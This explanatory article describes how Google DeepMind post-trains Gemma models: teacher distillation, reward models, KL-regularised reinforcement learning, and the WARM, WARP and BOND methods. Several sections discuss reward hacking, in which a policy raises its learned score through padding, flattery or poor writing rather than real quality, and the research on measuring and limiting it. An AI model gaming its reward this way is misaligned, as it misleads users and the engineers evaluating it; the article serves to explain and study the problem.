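# How Google Post-Trains Gemma: Teacher Distillation and Weight-Averaged Reward Models

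## What problem is Gemma's post-training trying to solve?

Gemma is Google DeepMind's family of open-weight language models, which means anyone may download the trained parameters and run or modify them. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest generation, whose models have 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, take images as well as text, and carry an Apache 2.0 licence. Pre-training teaches these models to predict text, and post-training turns them into assistants.

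Google DeepMind says Gemma 4's post-training is similar to Gemma 3's. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training with a larger teacher model and three in-house reinforcement-learning methods, BOND, WARM and WARP. Training relies on a learned score because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but a model trained hard enough against that score learns unintended ways to raise it. WARM and WARP in particular address this problem.

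### From a prompt to a score

In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was trained on 14 trillion tokens this way. If a model that has only been pre-trained is given the prompt "Why does bread go stale?", it responds with a plausible continuation. That may be an answer, or it may be more questions about bread, since the web also contains pages of questions.

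Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, and after it the model replies to the question. But the model learns by imitation, and each example has only one answer. The model therefore can't learn from an example that a clear explanation of what happens to starch is better than a vague one, or by how much.

In ordinary training, a model sees only the next token in the text, and every other token counts as wrong. Distillation uses a larger model, the teacher, which can supply a probability for each candidate token. After "Bread goes stale because its", the teacher might give 60% to "starch", 20% to "moisture" and small shares to other words. The smaller model, the student, trains to match these probabilities, so it learns more from each position in the text. Google DeepMind used distillation to pre-train all the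 Gemma 3 models and used it again in post-training. Even a student that matched its teacher perfectly would share the teacher's faults, so a stage that compares answers with one another is still useful.

That stage begins with a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer changed to give a single number. Someone samples two answers to the bread question, and a human labeller (or another AI model) picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the reward model trains on the following loss, given here in the form that Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, use:

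L(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the labeller preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The reward model, with parameters φ, gives answer y the score r_φ(x, y). E is the average over the preference dataset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is based on the 1952 Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a labeller prefers y⁺ is σ of the score gap. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, but if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. It also puts no direct constraint on the score of an answer that nobody compared.

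Reinforcement learning then uses the score. The model in training, now called the policy because it is a rule for choosing the next words, writes its own answers to the bread question; the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can wipe out abilities from pre-training or narrow the policy to a few stock replies. The usual objective therefore contains a brake, as Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, set out:

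maximise over π: E_x[ E_y r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_anchor(·|x) ) ]

The policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every answer y. E_x averages over prompts, and E_y averages over answers sampled from the policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_anchor(y|x) ) over those same answers. It is zero when the policy and anchor agree and grows as they diverge. The anchor is a reference model, commonly the SFT model the policy started from, and β sets how strongly divergence from it is penalized. With β at 0.1, an answer that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the anchor incurs a penalty of about 0.3 points of reward. A high β keeps the policy close to the anchor but also limits the reward the policy can reach.

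### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Suppose the longer answer usually won in the labelled pairs. A reward model can fit such data partly by rewarding length, and training will then push the policy toward longer answers. Its answer about stale bread grows to six paragraphs, with bullet points and a compliment on the question, and its score rises. This is reward hacking, where the policy gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Padding and flattery are familiar examples, and some hacked outputs are simply badly written.

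Measuring the effect against people would take a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The experimenters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and scored the same answers with the gold model, without using those scores to optimise the policy. They used either reinforcement learning, mostly with no KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

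The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The fitted constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and data, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how much real improvement the proxy delivers at the start, and β measures how fast that improvement decays. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from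 data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they then tested it up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement-learning formula less near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the smaller one. Most important for Gemma, changing the KL penalty did not change the relation between gold score and KL. The policy only stopped earlier on the same curve, much as if someone had ended the run. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds generally, a fixed KL penalty limits the damage from a poor reward model but does not raise the gold score for a given amount of drift.

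The experiment is now four years old, and it used another neural network as the "truth". Later work has found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

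Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the missing variable, the amount of preference data. In a simplified setting where every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, they prove that the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where s is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. So a KL budget much beyond log M buys nothing and invites overoptimisation. The logarithm is also unkind to anyone who hopes to label their way out. Doubling the gain that the data can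 support means quadrupling log M, which is roughly the step from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

In that simplified setting, the ceiling holds however one fits the reward model, so no way of combining reward models could exceed it. A better method could only come closer to it with the same labels. Real reward models are less constrained because they generalise to answers unlike any in the data, which the proof assumes does not happen.

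### Drift and noise

The WARM paper names two causes of reward hacking. One is distribution shift. The labelled pairs are collected before reinforcement learning, and every update moves the policy's answers further from them. If the labelled answers about bread were fifty to two hundred words long, the reward model has no evidence about a six-hundred-word answer but must still score it. Features that correlated with quality in the labelled data may not do so in the new answers. Reward models can also give more extreme scores to unfamiliar text, which pull the policy further in the same direction. Testing the reward model on held-out pairs is unlikely to reveal these problems, because those pairs also come from the old distribution.

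The other cause is noise in the labels. People tire or misread, and under pressure they fall back on easy cues such as length and politeness. As evidence, Ramé and colleagues cite what they consider a low rate of agreement, 72.6%, among the labellers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The figure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes its agreement rates as "quite high" for such a complex task and reports 77.3% for a separate group of labellers who produced none of the training data.

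Both descriptions are defensible. If every comparison had one right answer and labellers made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller was wrong about one time in six. But often there is no clear right answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons between summaries. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Agreement rates also miss the errors that people share. If all labellers favour longer answers, they agree with each other, and the reward model learns the bias without anyone noticing.

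Of the two causes, drift looks more fundamental. In the Gao experiment, the gold model labelled with perfect consistency, yet the gold score still fell. Gao and colleagues also work out the simplest case of noise, in which the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and both the reward and the error are normally distributed. When they select for a high proxy score, part of the gain comes from the error (half of it, if the two vary equally), but the true reward still rises. For the true reward to fall, there must be something else, such as errors that grow in the direction the policy is moving. Noise may well make those errors worse, because a reward model that memorises bad labels reproduces them in its scores.

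Before WARM, engineers could address this problem by gathering new labels on the policy's current answers, which is slow and expensive. They could also train several reward models and average their scores, a method called a prediction ensemble, expecting separate models to be less likely to make the same mistake on strange text. But an ensemble of ten reward models takes ten times the memory and computation of a single model at every scoring step.

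### One model from many

Weight averaging aims at the benefit of an ensemble for the price of a single model. Its modern form comes from image classification, where Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, looked at what happens after a team fine-tunes one pre-trained network many times with different settings. The usual practice is to keep the best and discard the rest. They averaged the parameters instead. For a network f with input x and k fine-tuned sets of parameters θ₁ to θₖ, the alternatives are:

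ensemble: (1/k) · Σ f(x, θᵢ)

soup: f( x, (1/k) · Σ θᵢ )

The ensemble runs k networks and averages what comes out. The soup averages first and runs one network.

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, so it is surprising that averaging the weights of two good networks can produce another good one. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains at length a second problem, which is the order of the neurons. If two neurons in a layer are swapped along with their connections, the network still computes exactly the same function. Suppose two reward models have two hidden neurons each. In one, the first neuron responds to accuracy and the second to tone, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both models work, but if they are averaged position by position, both neurons respond to the same equal mixture of accuracy and tone, and the averaged model can no longer tell the two apart. A layer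 of a thousand neurons has 1,000! equivalent orderings, so the neurons of two separately trained networks will almost never line up by chance.

Averaging therefore depends on a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that performance does not drop along the straight line between two sets of parameters. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested for it by training two copies of an image network on the same data in different random orders. When the copies were split before any training, with the same random parameters, the networks halfway between them did no better than guessing, in every case except the smallest network. When the copies were split a little later, this drop in performance disappeared. The split had to come after 3% of training for a small network on the CIFAR-10 image set, and after 20% for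 a larger one on ImageNet. Early training seems to determine which region of parameter space a network will end in.

A pre-trained model is long past that point, which is why these methods require shared pre-training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained parameters, but found one between two networks trained from random parameters, even when both started from the same ones. On ordinary photographs, the fine-tuned networks' parameters were also closer together, 193 units apart compared with 815 for the networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays the difference was much smaller, 200 compared with 255, so distance is not the whole explanation.

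The numbers from *Model soups* show where averaging pays. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, 72 times on ImageNet:

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on five shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Plain average of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of outputs | 81.19 | 50.77 |

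The greedy soup adds models one at a time and keeps only those that do not lower accuracy on held-out data. This excludes runs that have strayed too far, as can happen with a high learning rate. The plain average lost slightly on the original test but gained more than three and a half points on the shifted ones, such as sketches and unusual photographs. The gain on shifted data is encouraging for reward models, because a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing text unlike the labelled data. However, these models are image classifiers, and nothing was being optimised to exploit their mistakes. The WARM experiments examine whether the gain survives that kind of optimisation.

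Google's WARM averages reward models to produce a scorer with fewer errors for the policy, the model that writes the answers, to exploit. The scorer is used only in training and never reaches users. WARP averages the policies themselves to get more reward for a given amount of drift from the starting point. It works with whatever reward it receives, so if one reward model rewards padding and five policies all learn to pad, their average will very probably pad too, unless something pulls it back towards a model that never learned to.

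## What do the Gemma reports disclose, and what do they leave out?

WARM, WARP and BOND each have their own paper, with algorithms, settings and experiments. Google DeepMind has published much less about how it used them in Gemma. It describes the techniques and rewards behind Gemma 3 in only three sentences. The reports on the other generations add some detail, and the BOND paper and a developer guide add a little more.

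### An unnamed algorithm in Gemma 1

Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024) covers the first models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and their revision, Gemma 1.1. The team fine-tuned both sizes on English prompts with answers, some written by people and some generated by a model. It then trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on human raters' choices and trained the policy to increase that reward using what the team calls "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm". The report gives no name, formula or citation for the algorithm.

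The method's name appears in another paper, *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which states that Google used J-BOND, the practical version of the method, to fine-tune both sizes of Gemma 1.1. Google also used it for CodeGemma 1.1, a variant for programming, and RecurrentGemma, a variant that does not use the transformer architecture. Sessa and Dadashi were well placed to know, since they are also core contributors to the Gemma report. It is less clear whether the original Gemma 1 used J-BOND too, because the Gemma report describes a single recipe without separating the two versions, and *BOND* mentions only 1.1.

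J-BOND also uses weight averaging that the Gemma report doesn't mention. Its anchor is a running average of the policy's own weights. In their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, Sessa and colleagues moved the anchor 2% of the way towards the current policy at every step, but they don't say whether the released models used the same rate.

Of the four reports, only the first mentions reward hacking in its account of post-training. During reinforcement learning, the team had a second judge, a larger and more capable model, compare its models with baselines, both to limit reward hacking and to tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The team had already used this method to choose its fine-tuning data. The model under test and a baseline model each answered a set of held-out prompts, and the team shuffled each pair of answers and asked the judge which was better.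 There were separate prompt sets for instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety, and the judge used techniques such as reasoning step by step and following a written rubric.

*Gemma* does not explain how the comparisons limited hacking, but the logic is easy to reconstruct. If the policy starts losing to the baseline according to a different judge while its reward is still climbing, the run has probably gone too far, and an engineer can pick an earlier checkpoint or a stronger KL penalty. The judge is roughly equivalent to the gold reward model in the OpenAI experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, but it is a weaker safeguard. The gold model's scores defined the truth in that experiment, whereas a language model acting as judge has its own biases. If it shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, it will favor padded ones too. Choosing among runs by its verdicts also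 selects for answers that exploit its biases, though far less strongly than thousands of training updates would.

### Gemma 2's teacher and its larger reward model

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), which covers models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, is the first Gemma report to mention a teacher in post-training. For supervised fine-tuning, the team used a mix of real and synthetic prompts. Some came from LMSYS-chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the team discarded the answers in that collection. The teacher, which the report describes only as "a larger model", wrote most of the answers that Gemma 2 learned to imitate. The team also ran distillation on text that Gemma 2 itself had written.

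For reinforcement learning, the Gemma 2 team used the same prompts as in supervised fine-tuning and an algorithm "similar" to Gemma 1.1's. The Gemma 2 report cites the first Gemma report for that algorithm, but the first report doesn't name it. The BOND paper makes it likely that Gemma 2 also trained with some form of J-BOND.

Gemma 2 used a new reward model that was "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" and more oriented towards conversations with several turns. Taken literally, that means roughly 26 billion parameters for the smallest Gemma 2 and 270 billion for the largest. The team does not say whether each size had its own reward model or all three shared one. In the OpenAI experiment, larger proxy reward models gave better results, but the largest was only two and a half times the size of the policy. Gemma 2's team went much further in the direction that evidence supported.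 A prediction ensemble of reward models that large would also take a lot of compute, which would make averaging their weights an attractive alternative.

*Gemma 2*, however, does not state that the team averaged its reward model. It describes averaging the language models themselves, in two places. In the overview, the team averages "the models obtained after each phase". In a later paragraph on merging, the team averages models from runs of the whole pipeline with different hyperparameters. These may be the same operation. The overview could also mean that the team averaged the fine-tuned model with the reinforcement-learned one, which would move the policy partway back to its starting point.

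For merging, the team cites "Ramé et al., 2024", which is listed in the references as WARP, the paper on averaging policies. The references don't include WARM, the paper on averaging reward models, which Ramé and colleagues published five months earlier, in January 2024. Ramé was a core contributor to Gemma 2, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight. It is modest evidence that Gemma 2's reward model was a single large network.

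It is also unclear how much of WARP the team used. Merging separate runs corresponds to the second of WARP's three averaging steps. If the algorithm was close to J-BOND, it also included WARP's first step, a moving-average anchor. The text describes nothing like WARP's practice of repeating the procedure from an improved starting point.

### The three methods in Gemma 3

Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 report, published in March 2025, says that post-training relies on an improved version of distillation "from a large IT teacher", where IT stands for instruction-tuned, followed by reinforcement learning based on "improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP". It gives no details of the improvements.

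An instruction-tuned teacher has already been post-trained, so it is a better example for an assistant to imitate than a raw text predictor. But if that training left it with habits that earn high reward-model scores but don't please readers, the student will learn them too, before its own reinforcement learning begins.

The remaining two sentences concern rewards. The team used "a variety of reward functions" to improve helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability, and to reduce harmful output. The second sentence lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, feedback from executing code, and ground-truth rewards for solving mathematical problems. It is unclear from this wording whether the reward models learned from all three kinds of feedback or whether there were three separate sources of reward.

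Google's developer guide, *Introducing Gemma 3* (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025), suggests that the second reading is right. It lists four components of post-training: distillation from a larger instruction-tuned model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from "machine feedback" for mathematics, and reinforcement learning from execution feedback for code. The guide says the distillation goes "into the Gemma 3 pre-trained checkpoints", so it comes before reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning comes between them. The report's paragraph on techniques doesn't mention one, but its safety section says the team used supervised fine-tuning to steer the models away from undesirable behaviour.

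The direct checks make WARM harder to judge. If a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the known solution, the policy has no learned score to exploit, although a program can still pass weak tests for the wrong reasons. If Gemma 3 showed little reward hacking in mathematics or code, the checks might be the reason, and averaging could have contributed nothing there. Learned rewards and direct checks also need a common scale, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores, while a test usually gives a pass or a fail. BOND could ease the problem, since Sessa and colleagues base their ideal reward on how an answer ranks among other answers to the same prompt, and rescaling that preserves the order does not change the ranks. A prompt with both kinds of reward would still need a rule for weighing them, and Google DeepMind has not published one.

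Gemma 3's report also never gives a reason for choosing WARM. The WARM paper aims to resist reward hacking, and it is reasonable to assume that the Gemma team shared this aim, because several people worked on both. But the team might also have chosen weight averaging because it takes little compute, or because the averaged model scored better on internal tests.

### What Gemma 4 inherits

Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's post-training as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with one significant difference, a thinking mode in which the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Most of the report's post-training section covers data filtering and conversation format. The section doesn't mention a teacher, a reward model, or BOND, WARM and WARP, and those three methods are also missing from the report's reference list.

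Gemma 4 probably still uses the methods in some form. Alexandre Ramé, first author of the WARM and WARP papers, and Pier Giuseppe Sessa, first author of the BOND paper, are both core contributors to Gemma 4. But "similar" could also describe a recipe that replaced one of the three methods, so the claim that Gemma 4 uses WARM is an inference.

The thinking mode makes the inference less certain. A reasoning trace can be many times longer than the answer that follows it, and the KL divergence of a whole response adds up over its tokens. If the team applied the penalty to the trace and kept the same β, the penalty would therefore constrain the model much more than it did on Gemma 3's shorter responses. The team may have changed β, exempted the trace or done something else. The report does not disclose where the first reasoning traces came from, or whether the reward model sees the trace or only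 the answer. The direct rewards for mathematics and code would suit this mode, since they require checking only the end result, but their use here is also a guess.

The table sets out what each report contains on the main points.

| | Gemma 1 and 1.1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | None named, though some training answers are synthetic | "A larger model", which writes most answers and also guides the student on its own text | A large instruction-tuned model | Not stated |
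| Reward model | Trained on human preferences; size not stated | About ten times the policy's size; no statement that it is averaged | Weight-averaged, trained on human feedback | Not stated |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | "Novel" and unnamed; J-BOND for 1.1, according to Sessa and colleagues | "Similar" to Gemma 1.1's | Based on improved BOND, WARM and WARP | Not stated |
| Weight averaging | Not stated, but J-BOND has a moving-average anchor | Policies, after each phase and across hyperparameters | Reward models and policies | Not stated |
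| Other rewards | None stated; an automatic rater helps with tuning | None stated | Code execution and correct mathematical answers | Not stated |
| Main details withheld | The algorithm and the identity of the rater | The teacher, and how many models were averaged | The improvements and every setting | Nearly everything, including how the thinking mode was trained |

The empty-looking last column doesn't mean that Gemma 4 lacks these components. Google DeepMind covers them all with its one comparison to Gemma 3.

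### The missing settings

The algorithm in the WARP paper makes a convenient checklist of what an outsider would need in order to repeat the work. Besides a starting model, a reward model, a set of prompts and an optimiser, Ramé and colleagues list these quantities:

- I, the number of rounds
- M, the number of reinforcement-learning runs in each round
- T, the number of training steps in each run
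- μ, the rate at which the anchor follows the policy
- η, how far the next round's starting point moves towards the merged model
- β, the weight on the KL penalty

None of the four Gemma reports gives a value for any of these settings. The first two, the number of rounds (I) and the number of runs per round (M), largely determine how much compute training takes, because WARP needs I × M separate runs. Three rounds of four runs would mean training the policy twelve times. Ramé and colleagues say the method takes a lot of compute to train, so it would be useful to know whether Google used the full method or a lighter version for a model that it gives away.

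The Gemma reports don't disclose how many reward models were averaged together for WARM. An average of two models could behave quite differently from an average of ten, and the result could also depend on whether the models were nearly identical or made different mistakes. The Gemma 3 report refers to averaged reward models in the plural but doesn't give their number. The team may have had, for example, one for helpfulness and another for safety.

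The reports also omit the amount of preference data, so nobody outside Google can estimate how close Gemma's training came to the upper limit that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived in their simplified setting. They don't disclose whether the team collected new comparisons as the policy changed during training.

Google DeepMind calls its distillation and all three reinforcement-learning methods "improved", which might mean better-chosen settings or a substantially different algorithm. The published papers therefore describe the methods Gemma 3's team started from, but any step in them may have changed by the time the team trained the model.

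No report names the teacher, but its identity is easier to narrow down. Sanseviero and Schmid describe it as larger than the student, and Gemma 3's largest student has 27 billion parameters. No earlier model in the main Gemma series was bigger than that, so that student's teacher must have come from outside the series. The same reasoning applies to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A Gemini model, from Google's commercial family, is the obvious candidate, especially since Google DeepMind says it designed Gemma 3 together with the Gemini models. The data filtering fits this, because in every generation the team removed examples of "mistaken self-identification", such as an answer in which the assistant gives the wrong name for itself. However, answers copied from another company's model would need the same filter.

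The most serious gap for judging WARM and WARP is the lack of post-training ablations, experiments that change one component and measure the difference. The ablation section in *Gemma 2* covers distillation in pre-training, the design of the attention layers, network depth and the effect of prompt formatting. The one in the Gemma 3 report covers attention, long inputs, image resolution and the size of the pre-training teacher. Neither section tests post-training, and the Gemma 4 report has no ablation section.

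The nearest substitutes are two general statements, both without figures. *Gemma* states that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved results. All four reports state that adding training examples that hedge, refuse or attribute claims to the text in the prompt made answers more factual without harming other abilities. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind credits its new post-training recipe with large gains in mathematics, chat and other areas, but it compares only finished models. Gemma 3 also differed from Gemma 2 in its architecture, pre-training data and teaching process, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the recipe or of the averaging step within it.

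The open weights reveal only a little more about post-training. Google releases a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version of each Gemma 3 model, so anyone can measure how much the two differ. But the versions that Sanseviero and Schmid list don't include the reward models or the model as it stood after distillation and before reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from distillation and how much from reinforcement learning.

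## How does a small Gemma model learn from a larger teacher?

Before reinforcement learning, a small Gemma model (the student) has usually spent a long time imitating a larger model (the teacher). Google has used the teacher in three ways. In pre-training, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token of ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies target probabilities for every token in it. *Gemma 2* describes all three. The Gemma 3 report describes the pre-training method. For post-training, it cites the main on-policy distillation paper but doesn't state who wrote the text the student trained on.

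### Copying probabilities in pre-training

The Gemma 2 team minimised the cross-entropy between teacher and student:

min over P_S: Σ_x −P_T(x | x_c) · log P_S(x | x_c)

Here x_c is the text so far, and the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Ordinary training replaces P_T(x | x_c) with 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. The cross-entropy equals KL( P_T ‖ P_S ) plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of the teacher's uncertainty. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence.

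According to *Gemma 2*, the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve the state of the art by less than 1% to 2%, so the team used a larger teacher model to help small models learn more from each token. It trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models this way, on more than fifty times the compute-optimal amount of text (the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget). It trained the 27-billion-parameter model without a teacher.

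Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so a full set of targets is large. For each position, Google DeepMind samples 256 tokens, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It sets the teacher's probability for the rest to zero and rescales the sampled probabilities to add up to one. If the sampled tokens carry 98% of the teacher's probability, a token with 49% gets a target of 50%. The sample nearly always includes the likely tokens, and occasionally includes an unlikely one that keeping only the top 256 would exclude.

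Google's published tests of distillation all concern pre-training. In the main one, the Gemma 2 team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the distilled model averaged 67.7. Lack of text doesn't explain this large difference, since 500 billion tokens is ten times the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size. However, the comparison doesn't include the computation used to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, running a 7-billion-parameter model over a text takes slightly more computation than training a 2-billion-parameter model on it, so the distilled model needed about twice as much computation in total. That may be acceptable to a company that already has a teacher and is short of good text.

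The team also measured perplexity on held-out text. A model that gave equal probability to 20 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better. Distillation from the same 7-billion-parameter teacher lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 for a student with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 for one with 400 million, and from 17 to 15 for one with a billion. The benefit persisted as the student grew from a thirty-fifth of the teacher's size to a seventh.

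The best choice of teacher depended on the length of training. Earlier researchers had commonly found that a small student does better with a smaller teacher. When the Gemma 3 team compared a small and a large teacher over training runs of various lengths, the student did better with the small teacher in short runs but with the large one in long runs. The team suspects that the earlier studies often used settings where a weaker teacher helps by regularising the student, or discouraging it from fitting its training data too closely. The team reports only relative perplexity, without the sizes of the two teachers or any benchmark scores. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training, so this result would, if anything, favour a smaller teacher there, but Gemma 3's post-training used a large one.

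### Answers that the student did not write

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers requires only text from the teacher. At each position, the student trains on the single token the teacher chose. If the teacher samples from its own probabilities, the result is the same on average as copying those probabilities, because over enough samples a token with 60% probability turns up 60% of the time. With one answer per prompt, the student trains on a much noisier version of the target. But engineers can inspect the answers and remove bad ones before training starts.

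A student trained on text from the web or from a teacher learns to continue words it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose it begins an answer with "Bread goes stale because its water evaporates". This is a common misconception, since bread also goes stale in a sealed bag as its starch hardens. A good teacher would seldom start that way, so the student has seen few examples of how to continue and may build the rest of the answer on the mistake. Each further error takes it into less familiar text. A driving system trained only on recordings of careful drivers has a similar problem the first time it drifts out of its lane.

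Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took their remedy from research on imitation learning, where the learner acts and an expert then labels what it did. They call their method generalised knowledge distillation. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is no greater than λ, the student writes answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise, take a batch of prompts with ready-made answers.
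2. Run the teacher over these answers and read off its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position, and average over the answer.
4. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce that average.

In symbols, the student minimises

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · E_(x,y)~data [ D( p_T ‖ p_S )(y|x) ] + λ · E_x E_y~p_S [ D( p_T ‖ p_S )(y|x) ]

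where θ stands for the student's parameters, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's distributions, and D is the token-by-token average of whatever measure of distance the engineer picks. The setting λ is the share of training on the student's own text. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary distillation on fixed text, and at λ = 1 it is fully on-policy.

After "Bread goes stale because its water evaporates", the teacher might put most of its probability on a continuation such as "but that is only part of the story". The student learns from this how to recover from its own mistake. The teacher only has to read the finished answer in one pass, which is faster than writing one token by token. The student also needs less compute than the teacher to write an answer. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues found that on school mathematics problems, sampling answers from the student made training take about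 1.8 to 2.2 times as much compute as using a fixed set of answers.

The loop resembles reinforcement learning in that the student writes and a larger model evaluates. But the teacher gives a full set of target probabilities at every token, whereas a reward model would give one number for the whole answer. Unlike reinforcement learning, step 4 also treats the student's text as fixed and does not calculate how changing the parameters would change it. Training therefore does not reward the student for producing passages where it happens to agree with the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues treat the text as fixed to keep training stable and limit the compute it needs. They also assume that the student can already write passable answers, so they start with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning.

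### Which mistakes cost more

The choice of D matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere. Suppose that only three tokens are possible after "Bread goes stale because its". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Forward KL weights each log ratio by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's:

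forward: KL( p_T ‖ p_S ) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ −0.173 + 0.330 + 0 = 0.157

reverse: KL( p_S ‖ p_T ) = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.230 − 0.110 + 0 = 0.120

The units are nats, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. The two results are close here because the student's error is mild. Larger errors separate them:

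| Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.157 | 0.120 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.899, 0.001, 0.1 | 1.469 | 0.358 |
| 0.699, 0.3, 0.001 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.369 |

In the middle row, the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher often uses, and forward KL rises more than ninefold. In the bottom row, the student gives 10% to a token that the teacher almost rules out, and reverse KL rises instead. Forward KL thus penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher favours, while reverse KL penalises it for giving too much to tokens the teacher avoids. Gemma's pre-training loss is of the forward kind. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning is reverse KL, with the policy in the student's role and the anchor in the teacher's.

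Under forward KL, a small student has to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, so it assigns some to text the teacher would never produce. Under reverse KL, the student can concentrate on the teacher's main way of answering, which makes it more reliable but less varied.

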